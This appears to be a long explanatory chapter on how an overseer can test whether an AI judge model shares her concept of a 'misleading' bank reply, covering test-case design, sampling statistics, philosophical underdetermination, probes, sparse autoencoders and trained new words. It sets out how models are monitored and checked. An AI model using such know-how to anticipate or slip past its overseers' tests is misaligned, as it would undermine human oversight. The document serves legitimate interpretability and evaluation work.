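Some details support this explanation. The levels for an essay's cohesion describe visible features, such as transitional words, and the judges did almost as well as the raters on them (36% to 45%, against 45%). Across all the essay scores, Jev matched only 13.4% of the labels, but 50.4% after the researchers moved each of its scores up one level. It had ranked the essays sensibly but put the boundaries between levels in a different place. The researchers also used the same description of an "engaging" reply for two collections of dialogues. The judges scored close to the raters on one collection and about a level too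 low on the other, so the wording alone can't explain the difference.

But the researchers inferred the conventions from the judges' errors after the fact, and they call the account exploratory. One judge, Perplexity's Decider, doesn't fit it. Given the same criteria without any examples, it matched 47% or 51% of the essay labels, depending on the form of the question, compared with 51% for the raters. It would help to give the same text to untrained people, as the researchers propose. If these readers also score the essays too low, something is missing from the text, but if they agree with the trained raters, the problem lies with the judges.

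The bank's old labels may contain a convention too. Suppose the staff who made them never flagged a missing condition if it appeared on the first page of the account leaflet. A model that applies the written rule will look too strict, and the overseer may conclude that it has misunderstood her. Before correcting the model, she should ask the staff to explain some of the cases where its labels differ from theirs. She can then add the convention to the rule, or reject it because few customers have the leaflet in front of them.

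### Building a test

These experiments suggest that an overseer needs several kinds of test case.

| Kind of case | Example at the bank | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random cases | 300 of last month's replies | How often she and the model disagree in ordinary work | Rare kinds of reply |
| Borderline cases | A reply that mentions the lost interest only in its last line | Where each of them draws the line | How common such replies are |
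| Minimal pairs | The savings answer with and without a sentence on the lost interest | Whether a particular property changes the verdict | Properties nobody thought to vary |
| Reversed criteria | "Flag every reply that would not mislead its reader" | Whether the criterion affects the verdict at all | A consistent misreading |

She should draw random cases from the replies the model will have to judge. She should give her own verdicts before she sees the model's, and leave out any reply she used to explain the concept. For borderline cases, she also needs to know how much competent people disagree. If three of her five colleagues would flag a reply and the model passes it, the model's verdict matches the minority's, but the model hasn't necessarily misunderstood the concept.

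The two versions in a minimal pair should differ only in the relevant property, which is hard to arrange. Suppose a reply about a savings account is misleading because it omits that early withdrawal costs a year's interest. Disclosing this also makes the reply longer, so a model that simply prefers long replies would judge both versions correctly. The overseer can add a third version that has a harmless sentence of the same length in place of the disclosure. Or she can keep the original reply and remove the penalty from the account, which makes the reply a good one. If the model's verdict then changes, the wording can't explain why, so the model must be comparing the reply with the account's terms.

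When the overseer tests a model with a criterion and its reverse, she can first check that every possible reply meets exactly one of the two. She should also paraphrase the original criterion. If the paraphrase changes as many verdicts as the reversal does, the model is reacting to wording. A model that takes "mislead" to mean "state something false" will still pass this test, because its verdicts will reverse just as hers do.

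A model may also fail the test for a reason unrelated to its concept. *MalruleLib* (2026) tested whether models could answer mathematics problems as a student with a particular misconception would. They were far better at solving the problems than at reproducing the student's mistakes, perhaps because training had rewarded them for correct and helpful answers. Models may have similar difficulty following an instruction to flag all the good replies. If a model fails on the reversed criterion but handles the minimal pairs well, the overseer should suspect this difficulty before doubting the model's concept.

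### How many cases

If the model and the overseer disagree about a share p of all replies, the chance that n random replies contain no disagreement is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 1% and n at 300, this is 4.9%. So if 300 random replies contain no disagreement, the true disagreement rate is at most about 1%, with 95% confidence, just as 300 catches without a miss limited the miss rate. One disagreement raises this limit to about 1.6%.

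A low overall rate doesn't rule out a serious misunderstanding about something rare. If a kind of reply occurs once in 1,000, the chance that a sample of 300 contains none is 0.999³⁰⁰, or 74%. The sample would need about 3,000 replies for a 95% chance of including even one.

The narrow model described earlier disagreed with the overseer on 400 of 100,000 replies, or 0.4%. The chance of finding no disagreement in 300 random replies is therefore 0.996³⁰⁰, or about 30%. If she found none, she would correctly conclude that the model disagrees with her on fewer than 1% of replies, but it would still pass every reply that misleads only by omission.

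With the same effort, she could instead judge 30 replies of each of ten kinds, including omissions. If she found no disagreements among the 30 replies of one kind, her upper limit on the disagreement rate for that kind would be much weaker, at about 10%. But the narrow model would fail all 30 omissions.

Minimal pairs need even fewer cases because they test a specific alternative. A model that looks only for false statements gives the same verdict on both versions of the savings answer, so one pair is enough to detect it. A model that guesses would get both members of a pair right a quarter of the time, and five pairs in a row only about once in 1,000 attempts. Five correct pairs are therefore strong evidence that the disclosed cost mattered in those cases. They provide little evidence of how often the model will err next month, which the random sample is meant to estimate.

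These limits hold only if future replies resemble the tested ones, so a limit based on replies about savings would not cover replies about mortgages.

### Why no finite test fixes a concept

Suppose the bank could send a million different replies, and the overseer has tested 300 of them. There are 2⁹⁹⁹⁷⁰⁰ ways to sort the rest into misleading and not misleading, and every one is consistent with her results. The best-known versions of this problem come from three philosophers.

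Quine argued that a linguist can't tell whether "gavagai" means "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part" by asking speakers whether this gavagai is the same one as that. The linguist first has to decide which expression in their language means "the same", and according to Quine, he can make either reading fit the answer by translating that expression differently.

Nelson Goodman's version, from *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), concerns the future. It defines "grue" using a date some years from now. Something is grue if it is green and people examine it before that date, or if it is blue and they don't. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the same observations seem to support both the prediction that emeralds first examined after the date will be green and the prediction that they will be blue. Someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would need a date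 to define "green", so mentioning a date is not enough reason to reject "grue".

In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke applied the problem to what a speaker means. He imagined someone who has never added a number as large as 57, and defined a function called "quus":

x quus y = x + y if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise

This person answers 125 when asked for 68 + 57. A sceptic replies that the person must always have meant quus by "plus", so the answer should be 5. The person's past answers fit both plus and quus. He may say that he learned to add by counting, but the sceptic can reinterpret "count" too. He may also say that he was always disposed to answer 125. Kripke objected that people are also disposed to make mistakes, so what someone would say does not settle what he ought to say, given what he meant.

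"Grue" and "quus" matter more to an overseer than "gavagai" does, because they agree with the ordinary concepts on every case so far but give different verdicts on some new ones. A model with a concept of this kind might flag omissions in replies of under 200 words but only false statements in longer ones. It would pass a test made up only of short replies. A person would be unlikely to adopt such a rule, but a model might acquire something like it if all its training examples of omissions were short replies.

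### What narrows the choice

Teachers don't have to rule out quus when they teach a child to add, because people never consider most of the possible interpretations. The keystone argument also depends on this. If the overseer had a complete list of the ways a model could misread "misleading", one well-chosen case for each would be enough. In practice, the overseer needs to know what keeps the list short for people and whether the same thing keeps it short for models.

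One common answer is that people learn in similar ways. Quine himself later suggested that we share an innate sense, shaped by evolution, of which things are alike, so green things look alike to us and grue things do not. Models lack this innate sense, but they learn from text written by people who have it. *Agentic Large Language Models* mentions evidence that models trained only on text represent colour words in an arrangement similar to human colour perception, although they have never seen a colour. But the same overview reports that on some tasks, even reasoning models do better when the correct output is more probable text. This is a little like quus, since a rule should work the same way whether its result is common or rare.

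Studies of learning from a few examples test this answer more directly. In *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026), the solver sees three pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to ten new grids. The 1,600 puzzles cover 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside". Qwen3.5-27B, the best of the openly available models tested, got 63% of the new grids right, ranging from 83% on puzzles about the centre of a grid to 33% on counting. But every model solved all ten grids in fewer than 24% of the puzzles.

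The share of puzzles with all ten grids right would be close to 63% if a model either found the rule or missed it completely, and about 1% if it made mistakes at random at the same rate in every puzzle. The real figure lies in between, which suggests that models often found a rule that works for only some of the grids, or applied the right rule unreliably. Either way, one or two correct answers are poor evidence that a model has found the intended rule, so the overseer should test each property with several different replies.

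It is harder to say how people compare. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023), the smaller set of puzzles on which this one builds, excluded 67 of its 482 human participants because they failed at least two of the simplest puzzles or gave empty or nonsensical explanations. Excluding them is reasonable if the aim is to learn what attentive people can do, but it favours people in any comparison that keeps the model's careless answers.

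In *MalruleLib*, models reproduced a student's misconception correctly 32.3% of the time from a description of it, and 40.5% to 46.5% of the time from worked examples. An overseer whose concept differs from the usual one should therefore give the model decided cases as well as a definition. People's shared biases may lead them all to reject "grue", but the research on finches and politicians suggests that their concepts still vary more than they expect. An examiner can test for the one correct interpretation of "haiku", but there may be several correct interpretations of "misleading".

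A second answer relies on facts about the world instead of the learner. The philosopher David Lewis held that some properties are more natural than others, and that when several interpretations fit what people say, they mean the more natural one, other things being equal. Green is more natural than grue because green things resemble each other, while grue things are a mixture of two colours. If Lewis is right, a model that learns simple regularities in the world should arrive at many of the same concepts as people, at least for gold, rabbits and addition. Naturalness helps much less with "misleading", which depends on what a particular reader wants to know and would do. If either reading of the word is more natural, it is probably "contains a false statement", which would favour the model that approves the savings answer.

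The third answer is that meaning depends on the practice of a community. Goodman thought we are right to prefer "green" because people have long used it in successful predictions, and a model trained on their writing inherits that history. Kripke, following Wittgenstein, proposed that we can say someone means addition if his answers agree with ours often enough and others would correct him when his answers differ. This explains why we can ordinarily trust him to add up a bill, but it doesn't refute the sceptic, because no fact about the person alone settles what he means.

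Kripke also considered a machine that adds. Real machines break down, and he argued that whether an output is a malfunction depends on what the designer intended. This helps less with a trained model, because no designer wrote its rule for "misleading". The standard has to come from the people who use the model's verdicts. Those people also have to correct the model, because a group of judge models that all accept the narrow reading would keep agreeing with one another and never correct it.

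It is therefore reasonable to trust the model with the word partly because the overseer can still correct it after the first test. She could judge 100 random live replies every week before seeing the model's verdicts. A kind of reply that occurs once in 1,000 would have only about a 10% chance of appearing in any one week's sample, but more than a 99% chance of appearing among the 5,200 replies she would read over a year.

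## Looking for the concept inside the model

Weekly checks of live replies reveal a wrong concept only after it has produced a wrong verdict. Inspecting the model's internal activity might warn the overseer earlier. For example, a model may have matched her verdicts in every test only by relying on the accidental clue from the reference game, which was that a reply never mentions interest. If she could find that clue represented inside the model, she would know which replies to test next.

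*Getting aligned on representational alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) notes that systems with very different internal representations can behave identically, just as the sorting programs quicksort and bubblesort return the same list after different steps. But these two programs return the same result for every possible list, so an internal difference of that kind would never affect the overseer.

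The methods for finding such differences all start from activations, the numbers that each layer of a neural network computes while it processes an input. Each layer of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B produces 4,096 activations for each token. Recording them requires access to the network itself, so an overseer who uses a model through a company's website needs the company's help.

### Comparing similarity structure

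No one knows which of those 4,096 numbers, if any, corresponds to something in a person's mind. Researchers can avoid this problem by testing whether the person and the model treat the same things as similar. Muttenthaler and colleagues describe such a study as a series of choices: which items to use, which two systems to compare, what to measure in each, how to turn the measurements into a representation, and how to compare the results. In one of their examples, researchers recorded monkeys' neurons with electrodes and people's brain activity with a scanner. The two kinds of recording have little in common, but each yields a table of how differently the brain responded to each pair of pictures, and researchers can compare the tables.

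The overseer could do the same with a few replies:

1. She rates how different each pair of replies is in its effect on the reader, from 0 to 10.
2. Someone records the model's activations for each reply at one layer and calculates the distance between each pair, for example as 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them.
3. She ranks the pairs in both tables and correlates the ranks.

Suppose she uses the six pairs that can be made from four replies: the savings answer, a reply that gives a false interest rate for the same account, the reply that calls a transfer to France free, and a sound reply about the savings account.

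| Pair | Overseer's rating (rank) | Model's distance (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| Savings answer and transfer reply | 1 (1) | 0.7 (5) |
| Savings answer and false rate | 3 (2) | 0.2 (2) |
| False rate and transfer reply | 4 (3) | 0.8 (6) |
| Transfer reply and sound reply | 7 (4) | 0.6 (4) |
| Savings answer and sound reply | 8 (5) | 0.1 (1) |
| False rate and sound reply | 9 (6) | 0.3 (3) |

If d is the difference between a pair's two ranks and n is the number of pairs, the rank correlation is:

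1 − 6 · Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − 6 · 50 / 210 = −0.43

A value of 1 would mean the same order and −1 the reverse. This layer seems to group replies by topic, because it places the savings answer closest to the sound reply about the same account. The model may still represent whether a reply is misleading, either more weakly than it represents the topic or in another layer.

The result depends heavily on the items. If the sound reply had been about transfers and the three misleading ones about savings, a model that sorted only by topic would have achieved a high correlation. The result also depends on the layer. *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?* (2026) found that the layer closest to human behaviour varied markedly between image models. It was the last layer in all the convolutional networks, but a middle one in vision transformers trained on pictures paired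 with text. A researcher who tries every layer and reports the best score on the same items will overstate the match, so it is better to choose the layer on one set of items and measure the correlation on another.

Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, used similarity judgements to find and reduce a difference between people and image models. People saw three pictures and chose the odd one out. The researchers worked out each model's choice from the similarities between its activations for the three pictures. They then adjusted one model to imitate human choices, used it to label many new sets of three pictures, and trained other models on those labels. The table shows how often the models chose the same picture as most people. Guessing would give 33%.

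| Kind of choice | Before training | After training | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between broad categories | 36% to 57% | 66% to 69% | 62% |
| Within one category | 46% to 63% | 59% to 63% | 66% |
| At a category boundary | 70% to 94% | Up to 93% | 89% |

A model can exceed the human benchmark because individual people often depart from the majority.

Before the training, one image classifier did little better than guessing on broad categories, although classifiers of its type came close to the human benchmark at category boundaries. It placed lizards near some plants and fruits that had similar colours, textures or backgrounds. A test of whether it recognised lizards might not have revealed this, but the grouping could cause errors if someone used a single picture of a lizard to teach it the category "animal". After the training, lizards lay closer to other animals. Across ten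 collections of pictures and several models, the models got better at learning a category from one example in 32 of 40 cases.

That is some evidence that similarity structure can predict how a model will extend a concept to new cases. But the 2023 survey cites work in which models very unlike people also learned well from a few examples, while models with medium similarity did worse. Overall similarity is also an imprecise measure for the overseer, because replies differ in topic, length and tone as well as in whether they mislead.

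### Probes

A probe looks for one particular concept. To build one, the overseer labels a collection of replies as misleading or sound, and someone records the model's activations for each. A simple classifier then learns a weight for each activation. If h is the list of activations, w the list of weights and b a constant, the probe's estimate of the probability that a reply is misleading is:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

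Training adjusts w and b until the estimates fit the labels. The overseer then tests the probe on labelled replies left out of training.

A probe can score high on this test without having learned the concept. Suppose she takes 500 misleading replies from complaints about complicated products and 500 sound ones from everyday questions, and that 450 of the misleading replies but only 50 of the sound ones have more than 100 words. A probe that simply labels replies over 100 words as misleading will classify 900 of the 1,000 correctly. It will also classify about 90% of new replies from the same two sources correctly, so the usual test won't reveal the problem.

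Matched pairs will expose a probe that detects only length. The overseer can reuse the two equally long versions of the savings answer, only one of which mentions the lost interest. Such a probe classifies both the same way, so it gets exactly one right.

*Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) describes a benchmark based on the same problem. A classifier learns to recognise a person's profession from a model's internal features, but profession and gender are correlated in the training data. Researchers then switch off the features that seem to carry gender and measure the classifier's accuracy on data without that correlation. The overseer could similarly test her probe on a collection with equal numbers of long and short replies in each group.

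Even a probe that passes these tests shows only that the model's activations contain enough information to apply the overseer's concept. The probe is trained on her labels, so it detects her concept rather than the model's. The activations of a model that flags only false statements may well contain the information that the savings answer leaves out the lost interest, without that information affecting the model's verdict. A probe could then detect the omission perfectly even though the model never flags one. Training a second probe on the model's own verdicts and checking where the two probes disagree would help, although the second probe can also pick up accidental patterns.

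### Sparse autoencoders

To train a probe, someone has to name the concept beforehand. A sparse autoencoder starts from the activations alone, so it could in principle reveal a property that the overseer hasn't thought of. Networks appear to represent more concepts than they have neurons, and a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The autoencoder tries to separate them. It converts the activations x into a longer list of features z, most of which are zero, and then rebuilds x from the features:

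z = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂z + b₂

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and the matrices W₁ and W₂ and the constants b₁ and b₂ come from training, which minimises:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σz

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction, the second penalises active features, and λ sets the balance between them. Researchers usually name a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly.

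This procedure doesn't require the features to match human concepts. One concept may be split among several features, or two concepts that often occur together may share one. Brzozowski and Chung report that training runs that differ only in their random starting point often produce different features, and that about 20% of the features in a standard small autoencoder never became active. Their method reduced both problems. Still, an overseer who finds no feature for "misleading" in one autoencoder might find one in another.

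Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, tested how well features match concepts that people had already labelled. They used the image models CLIP and DINOv2 and two collections of pictures, one of birds labelled for 312 attributes, such as a striped breast, and one of everyday scenes labelled for 80 kinds of object.

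They began by treating each feature as on or off for each picture and looking for the features that best fitted each label. Their measure of fit, F1, combines precision (the share of pictures with the feature on that have the label) and recall (the share of pictures with the label that have the feature on):

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a feature is on for 50 of the bank's replies, and 30 of these are among the 40 that mislead by omission. Its precision is 0.6, its recall is 0.75 and its F1 is 0.67. If the feature responds only to omitted fees, a second feature for omitted penalties might be on for the other ten misleading replies. Klotz and colleagues therefore allowed up to three features per concept and counted the concept as present if any of them was on. These combinations matched the labels better than single features did, but all the autoencoders still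 matched them less well than probes trained on the same activations.

A good fit may still depend on something that merely accompanies the concept. To check for this, the researchers used an image editor to make pairs of pictures that differed in one respect. In some pairs a bird's plain breast became spotted, while in others an umbrella disappeared from a street scene. After filtering out bad edits, they had 2,933 pairs of birds and 2,534 pairs of scenes. They scored the features by:

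score = (average change for the added attribute) − (average change for the removed attribute)

A group of features that switches on counts as +1, and one that switches off counts as −1. Suppose that in 100 edits from plain to spotted, the "spotted" features switch on 60 times and off 10 times, while the "plain" features switch off 40 times and on 10 times. The averages are 0.5 and −0.3, so the score is 0.5 − (−0.3) = 0.8. The best possible score is 2 for birds but only 1 for the scenes, because the scene edits only remove objects.

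Trained autoencoders clearly outscored untrained ones, whose scores were close to zero. Any sound measure should show this difference, but one existing measure the researchers tested gave an untrained autoencoder the higher score. A better fit to the labels did not always come with a better response to the edits. For one type of autoencoder trained on CLIP's activations for the birds, the fit kept improving up to 2,048 features, while the response to edits peaked early and then fell sharply. Having more features may increase the chance that one fits the labels for the wrong reason.

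Features also wrongly switched on or off when their matched attributes had not been edited, in 12% of cases for the scenes and 21% for the birds. Rare concepts caused a different problem. Very few birds in the collection have purple underparts, and none of the four pictures that most strongly activated the matched features showed one. A concept like "misleading" might have the same problem if only 1% of replies are misleading, and the overseer might have to add many examples before an autoencoder could represent it. However, these were image models, and there seems to be no comparable result for misleading text.

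### Training features to match named concepts

In *AlignSAE*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) reserved one feature for each concept in advance instead of searching for a match afterwards. They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on invented biographies of 1,000 people. The concepts were six kinds of fact: birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and work city.

They first trained the autoencoder in the ordinary way, then added three goals to its training. The reserved feature for a concept should be the most active one when a question asks about that concept, the other features should not carry the same information, and the reserved features should be enough to predict the answer. At the best layer, the right feature was the most active for every test question in familiar wording and for 91.2% of questions in new wording. Guessing would be right about 17% of the time.

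To measure how widely an ordinary autoencoder spreads a concept, they calculated an effective number of features. If Bₖ is feature k's share of the total activity for a concept, this number is:

exp(−Σ Bₖ · log Bₖ)

The measure equals 1 if only one feature contributes and 1,000 if a thousand features contribute equally. Ordinary autoencoders scored in the hundreds to thousands, and AlignSAE scored about 1. The comparison exaggerates the difference. By the paper's definition, AlignSAE's score covers only its reserved features, so it could not have exceeded six, while an ordinary autoencoder's score presumably includes features that respond to any question. Even so, an overseer probably shouldn't expect to find her concept in a single ready-made feature.

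Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the one-to-one match comes from their training and may not reflect how GPT-2 itself organises the facts. A reserved feature for "misleading" would have the same weakness as a probe, because it would follow the overseer's labels. If her misleading examples were mostly long, the feature might respond to length instead.

### Testing whether the model uses the concept

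To find out whether a model uses something in its activations, researchers change it and observe whether the model's behaviour changes. Yang and colleagues asked GPT-2 for a person's birth date while strengthening the feature for "university". In one case, the answer changed from 24 March 1964 to Wesleyan University, which was correct for that person. At the best strength, this method produced the correct new answer 84.7% of the time according to the paper's detailed results, although its abstract gives 94.8%. It succeeded 54% of the time at half that strength and 23% at five times that strength. An overseer who tries only one strength could therefore wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use a feature.

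The experiments also show that being able to identify a concept inside a model does not guarantee being able to control it. When the researchers left out the goal of keeping information away from the other features, the right reserved feature was still the most active for 69% of newly worded questions, but swaps almost never worked. In a harder task with questions such as "Who is the classmate of the mentor of Barbara?", a probe identified the relationship about 100% of the time, but changing the activations along the probe's direction altered the answer less reliably than changing AlignSAE's features did.

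Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, measured the gap between a match and use in five open models of up to nine billion parameters. They compared two runs of the same model, so their results do not concern a match between a person and a model. In one run the model answered a question directly, and in the other it wrote out its reasoning first. An autoencoder identified the features that were active at the answer in both runs. The researchers then subtracted the contribution of these shared features from the activations in the direct run and measured how far the probability of the answer fell:

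Δp = P(answer, original activations) − P(answer, shared features removed)

If the probability fell from 0.90 to 0.25, for instance, Δp would be 0.65.

The amount of overlap between the two runs barely predicted the size of this effect. Questions with above-median overlap had an above-median effect 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the two were unrelated. But removing the shared features lowered the probability by roughly 0.1 to 0.9, depending on the model and task, while removing the same number of other active features changed it by about 0.

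The researchers also tried keeping only the shared features and discarding everything else. On average, this restored 105% of the original probability, compared with 45% for random active features. A figure above 100% means the model became more confident in its answer than before. The results varied widely between models, though. For Llama, random features restored more than 90% on all three tasks, so the shared features had little special importance in that model.

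The shared features may matter largely because they include the most active ones. Removing the same number of the most active features lowered the probability slightly more than removing the shared ones did. Some shared features are also very general, and removing a feature that helps the model answer any question will disturb the answer. On one set of logic questions, the effect in Llama fell to 30% of its original size when the researchers left out features that appeared in more than 90% of the questions.

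A test at the bank needs controls for both possibilities. Suppose the overseer has found features that seem to stand for "leaves out a cost". If the model uses them as their name suggests, it should pass the savings answer once they are removed, but still flag the false interest rate. Adding them while the model checks a sound reply should make it flag that reply. Removing other features of similar strength shouldn't change any of these verdicts. Without the false interest rate for comparison, she couldn't tell whether she had removed one concept or damaged the model's ability to flag anything.

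### What a label can hide

A feature's name is someone's summary of a few examples, and it may be wrong about the rest. Klotz and colleagues found a feature that matched the label "sports ball", but the four pictures that activated it most were all about tennis, and one showed no ball. Features matched to "orange upperparts" responded to orange birds even when the orange was on the underside. A person who read only the names would have thought the model shared both concepts.

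*Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence for this objection because the names in the study passed several checks. The researchers used 4.7 million human odd-one-out choices to find 68 dimensions along which people compare objects, and simulated choices to find 70 for VGG-16, an older image classifier. Twelve people named each of the network's dimensions after looking at its top pictures. Many of the names, such as "food", "round" or "green", were as natural as those for the human dimensions.

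The researchers then checked the names by highlighting the parts of each picture that affected a dimension, generating new pictures that scored highly on it, and altering the colour, shape or background of existing ones. The results largely fitted the names. But comparing the network's dimensions directly with the human ones revealed substantial differences. The human dimensions mostly concerned what an object is or is for, whereas the network relied more on how it looks. The network's dimensions only approximated the human ones and were less consistent than their names implied.

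An overseer could make the same mistake with a feature she has named "hides a cost". Replies that hide a cost often sound reassuring, so the feature may instead respond to phrases such as "at any time" and "without notice". All its top examples would fit the name, but it would not respond to a blunt reply that leaves out a penalty.

The overseer can best answer the objection by using a feature's name to predict when the feature will activate, then testing those predictions. If it stands for "sports ball", it should switch off when someone removes the ball but keeps the tennis court. If it stands for "hides a cost", it should activate on the blunt reply but not on a reassuring one that hides nothing. Mahner's results show that the top examples are not enough. The overseer also needs replies that activate the feature weakly or not at all, and she should compare its activity with her own verdicts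 on all the replies.

This reply is a convincing defence of careful inspection, but accepting it means giving up the hope that inspection could replace testing on cases. Any finite set of responses will fit more than one name for a feature, just as any finite set of verdicts will fit more than one concept. Inspection can still suggest specific differences that an overseer might never have thought to test, such as "responds to tennis" and "ignores where the orange is".

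### When internal and behavioural evidence conflict

Suppose the model passes all of the overseer's behavioural tests, but the inspection suggests that it relies on reassuring phrases. She should treat this as a reason for more tests, because the inspection could be wrong. As an invented example, say she estimates a 10% chance of a seriously different concept after the behavioural tests. The inspection raises an alarm for 80% of models with such a concept and 20% of those without one. An alarm then raises her estimate to about 31%, because 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18) ≈ 0.31. Without an alarm, it falls to about 3%. Real rates for a concept like "misleading" are hard to find, so she can't yet reliably calculate how much an alarm should change her estimate.

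She can, however, write blunt replies that hide a cost and reassuring replies that don't. If the model misclassifies them, the alarm was justified. If it classifies enough of them correctly, she has good reason to trust it on replies of this kind, whatever the features are called. If she can't write cases that separate the two explanations, for instance because the suspicious property appears only in very long conversations that she can't reproduce, she should have a person review the model's classifications wherever that property might matter.

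The opposite conflict can also occur, where a probe reliably detects omissions but the model keeps passing the savings answer. The bank should not rely on this model, however well the probe does, because the model's verdicts decide which replies reach customers. But if the probe's result holds up on matched pairs, the model already represents the omission and may be easier to fix. A clearer rule or a few decided cases may be enough to make the omission affect its verdicts. If the probe finds nothing, the model may never have related the reply to the terms of the account, and the overseer could try including those terms in the instruction before she changes the rule.

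## When only one side has the concept

The methods so far assume that the overseer and the model each have some version of the concept, but sometimes only one of them does. A model may need a concept that no existing word conveys to it, and a program that plays chess better than any person may use ideas that people have never had. An overseer may also have a clear concept but be unable to apply it to a case that is too complicated for her to judge.

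### Giving the model a new word

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that people and AI systems need new words to understand each other. They picture human concepts and machine concepts as two overlapping sets, and expect that even the concepts in the overlap would differ on close inspection. One of their examples is a neuron whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative. Its discoverers called it the "sentiment neuron", which suggests that the network has the human concept of sentiment. A new label would remind people that the network's concept is probably not quite the same as theirs.

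New words also save effort. In a talk, *Alignment and Interpretability*, Kim (2023) described the Korean concept of *jeong*, an affection somewhere between liking and love that is never romantic and only grows over time. That description gives a rough idea, but it is too long to repeat in every sentence. Hewitt and colleagues consider the objection that existing words are enough because a long description can probably convey any concept. They reply that short words are easier to combine, as "house" is in "houseboat" and "courthouse". This is a good reason to want new words, but it doesn't show that we can't understand AI without them, since a term can be defined in existing words, as when a lawyer defines "material omission" in ordinary English before using it.

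A definition helps only if someone can write one. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, gave a model new words by means of examples. A language model represents each word it reads by a list of numbers, called an embedding. The method changes only the embedding of the new word:

1. The researchers add the word to the model's vocabulary and start its embedding off as a copy of an unrelated word's, such as "single".
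2. They collect questions and follow each with "Give me a ___ answer", with the new word in the gap. Each question comes with an answer that has the intended property and one that doesn't.
3. Training adjusts the new embedding until the model favours the answers with the property. Every other number in the model stays the same.

The model therefore behaves exactly as before whenever the new word is absent. Hewitt and colleagues used Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, and taught it words for seven properties of answers, with 2,100 training examples for each. They measured how far each word moved the model from its normal behaviour towards that of the training answers:

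gap closed = (score with the word − normal score) / (score of training answers − normal score)

For example, Gemma's answers normally averaged 42.9 sentences, while the training answers for the "single sentence" word averaged 1.2. A word that reduced Gemma's average to 22 would have closed half the gap.

The researchers then asked Gemma what its new words meant, although its training had included no definitions. They asked for synonyms and longer descriptions. A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, combined the answers to twelve such questions into one instruction. To test a synonym or description, the researchers put it in the prompt in place of the new word and measured the gap again, a method they call plug-in evaluation.

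| Property of the answers | Trained word | Long description | First synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very long | 36% | 39% | −1% |
| Short | 105% | 110% | 36% |
| One sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% |
| Flattering | 103% | 100% | 17% |
| Refuses to answer | 95% | 76% | 23% |
| Wrong | 103% | 127% | 13% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 25% |

### What the model's descriptions are worth

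When Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for synonyms of the trained word for "single sentence", it replied that the word was Ancient Greek for "not" or "without", and its list included "lack", which surprised them. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut the average length from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, 65% of the way to a single sentence. The same request cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's median answer from 37 sentences to 4, although that model had never been given the trained word. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms because they affect models much as the trained word does but look unrelated to people.

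"Lack" may be less alien than this suggests. A person asked for a tiramisu recipe and told to give "a lack answer" might also guess that they should leave something out. The researchers report no test with people, so it is unclear how many of these synonyms only machines would understand.

Some of the synonyms may also be left over from the start of training. The word that produced wrong answers and the word that produced answers full of "like" both started with a copy of the embedding for "single". Gemma gave "small", "tiny" and "little" as synonyms for the first, and "solitary", "lone" and "isolated" for the second. The word for short answers started as "accurate", and its synonyms included "exact" and "precise". To learn what training has added to a word, researchers could train it several times from different starting points and trust only the parts of the description that recur.

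The long descriptions did much better, but a description can pass the plug-in test and still mislead a reader. The training answers for the "wrong" word were supposed to be factually wrong or seriously flawed. The description instead told the model to reply with a randomly chosen word or "a random string of characters", and not to use complete sentences. This description closed 127% of the gap. A judge model had rated how wrong each answer was from 1 to 10, and a random string is almost never a correct answer. The training answers averaged 7.6, while the answers produced with the description averaged about 9.3.

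Someone who relied on this description would expect nonsense and be unprepared for a fluent answer that contains a false claim. The plug-in test shows that a description and a word move the same score in the same direction, but the answers they produce may be quite different, and the description can work without anyone understanding it.

The bank could have the same problem if the overseer trained a word on her verdicts and the model described it as "replies that sound too reassuring". As with a feature's name, a good overall match between the word and the description would not be enough, so she should compare the verdicts they produce on each reply.

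### When a new word helps

For simple properties, ordinary language may work just as well. Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) trained two new words on another small model, Mistral 7B, in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*. The word for answers of under 50 words closed 95.5% of the gap, and a plain instruction closed 94.8%. For answers suited to schoolchildren, the word closed 69.2% and the instruction 85.7%.

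In the position paper's test, an older Gemma model never met the length limits when the prompt said "Ensure that the response is at least 600 words", but it often did after the researchers replaced "ensure" with a trained word. Gemma presumably had the concept of 600 words already. The new word was useful, but it seems to have made Gemma follow the instruction better rather than given it a concept it lacked.

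The case for a trained word is stronger when the property is hard to put into words. Hewitt and colleagues trained a word for answers that are more probable than a reference answer under a Gemini model, and it is hard to say what such answers have in common. Gemma produced one 67% of the time when the request contained the trained word, and 28% when it contained five examples instead. But examples may work better with a stronger model. In a test of five simpler properties, ten examples in the prompt closed 46% of the gap for Gemma and 96% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

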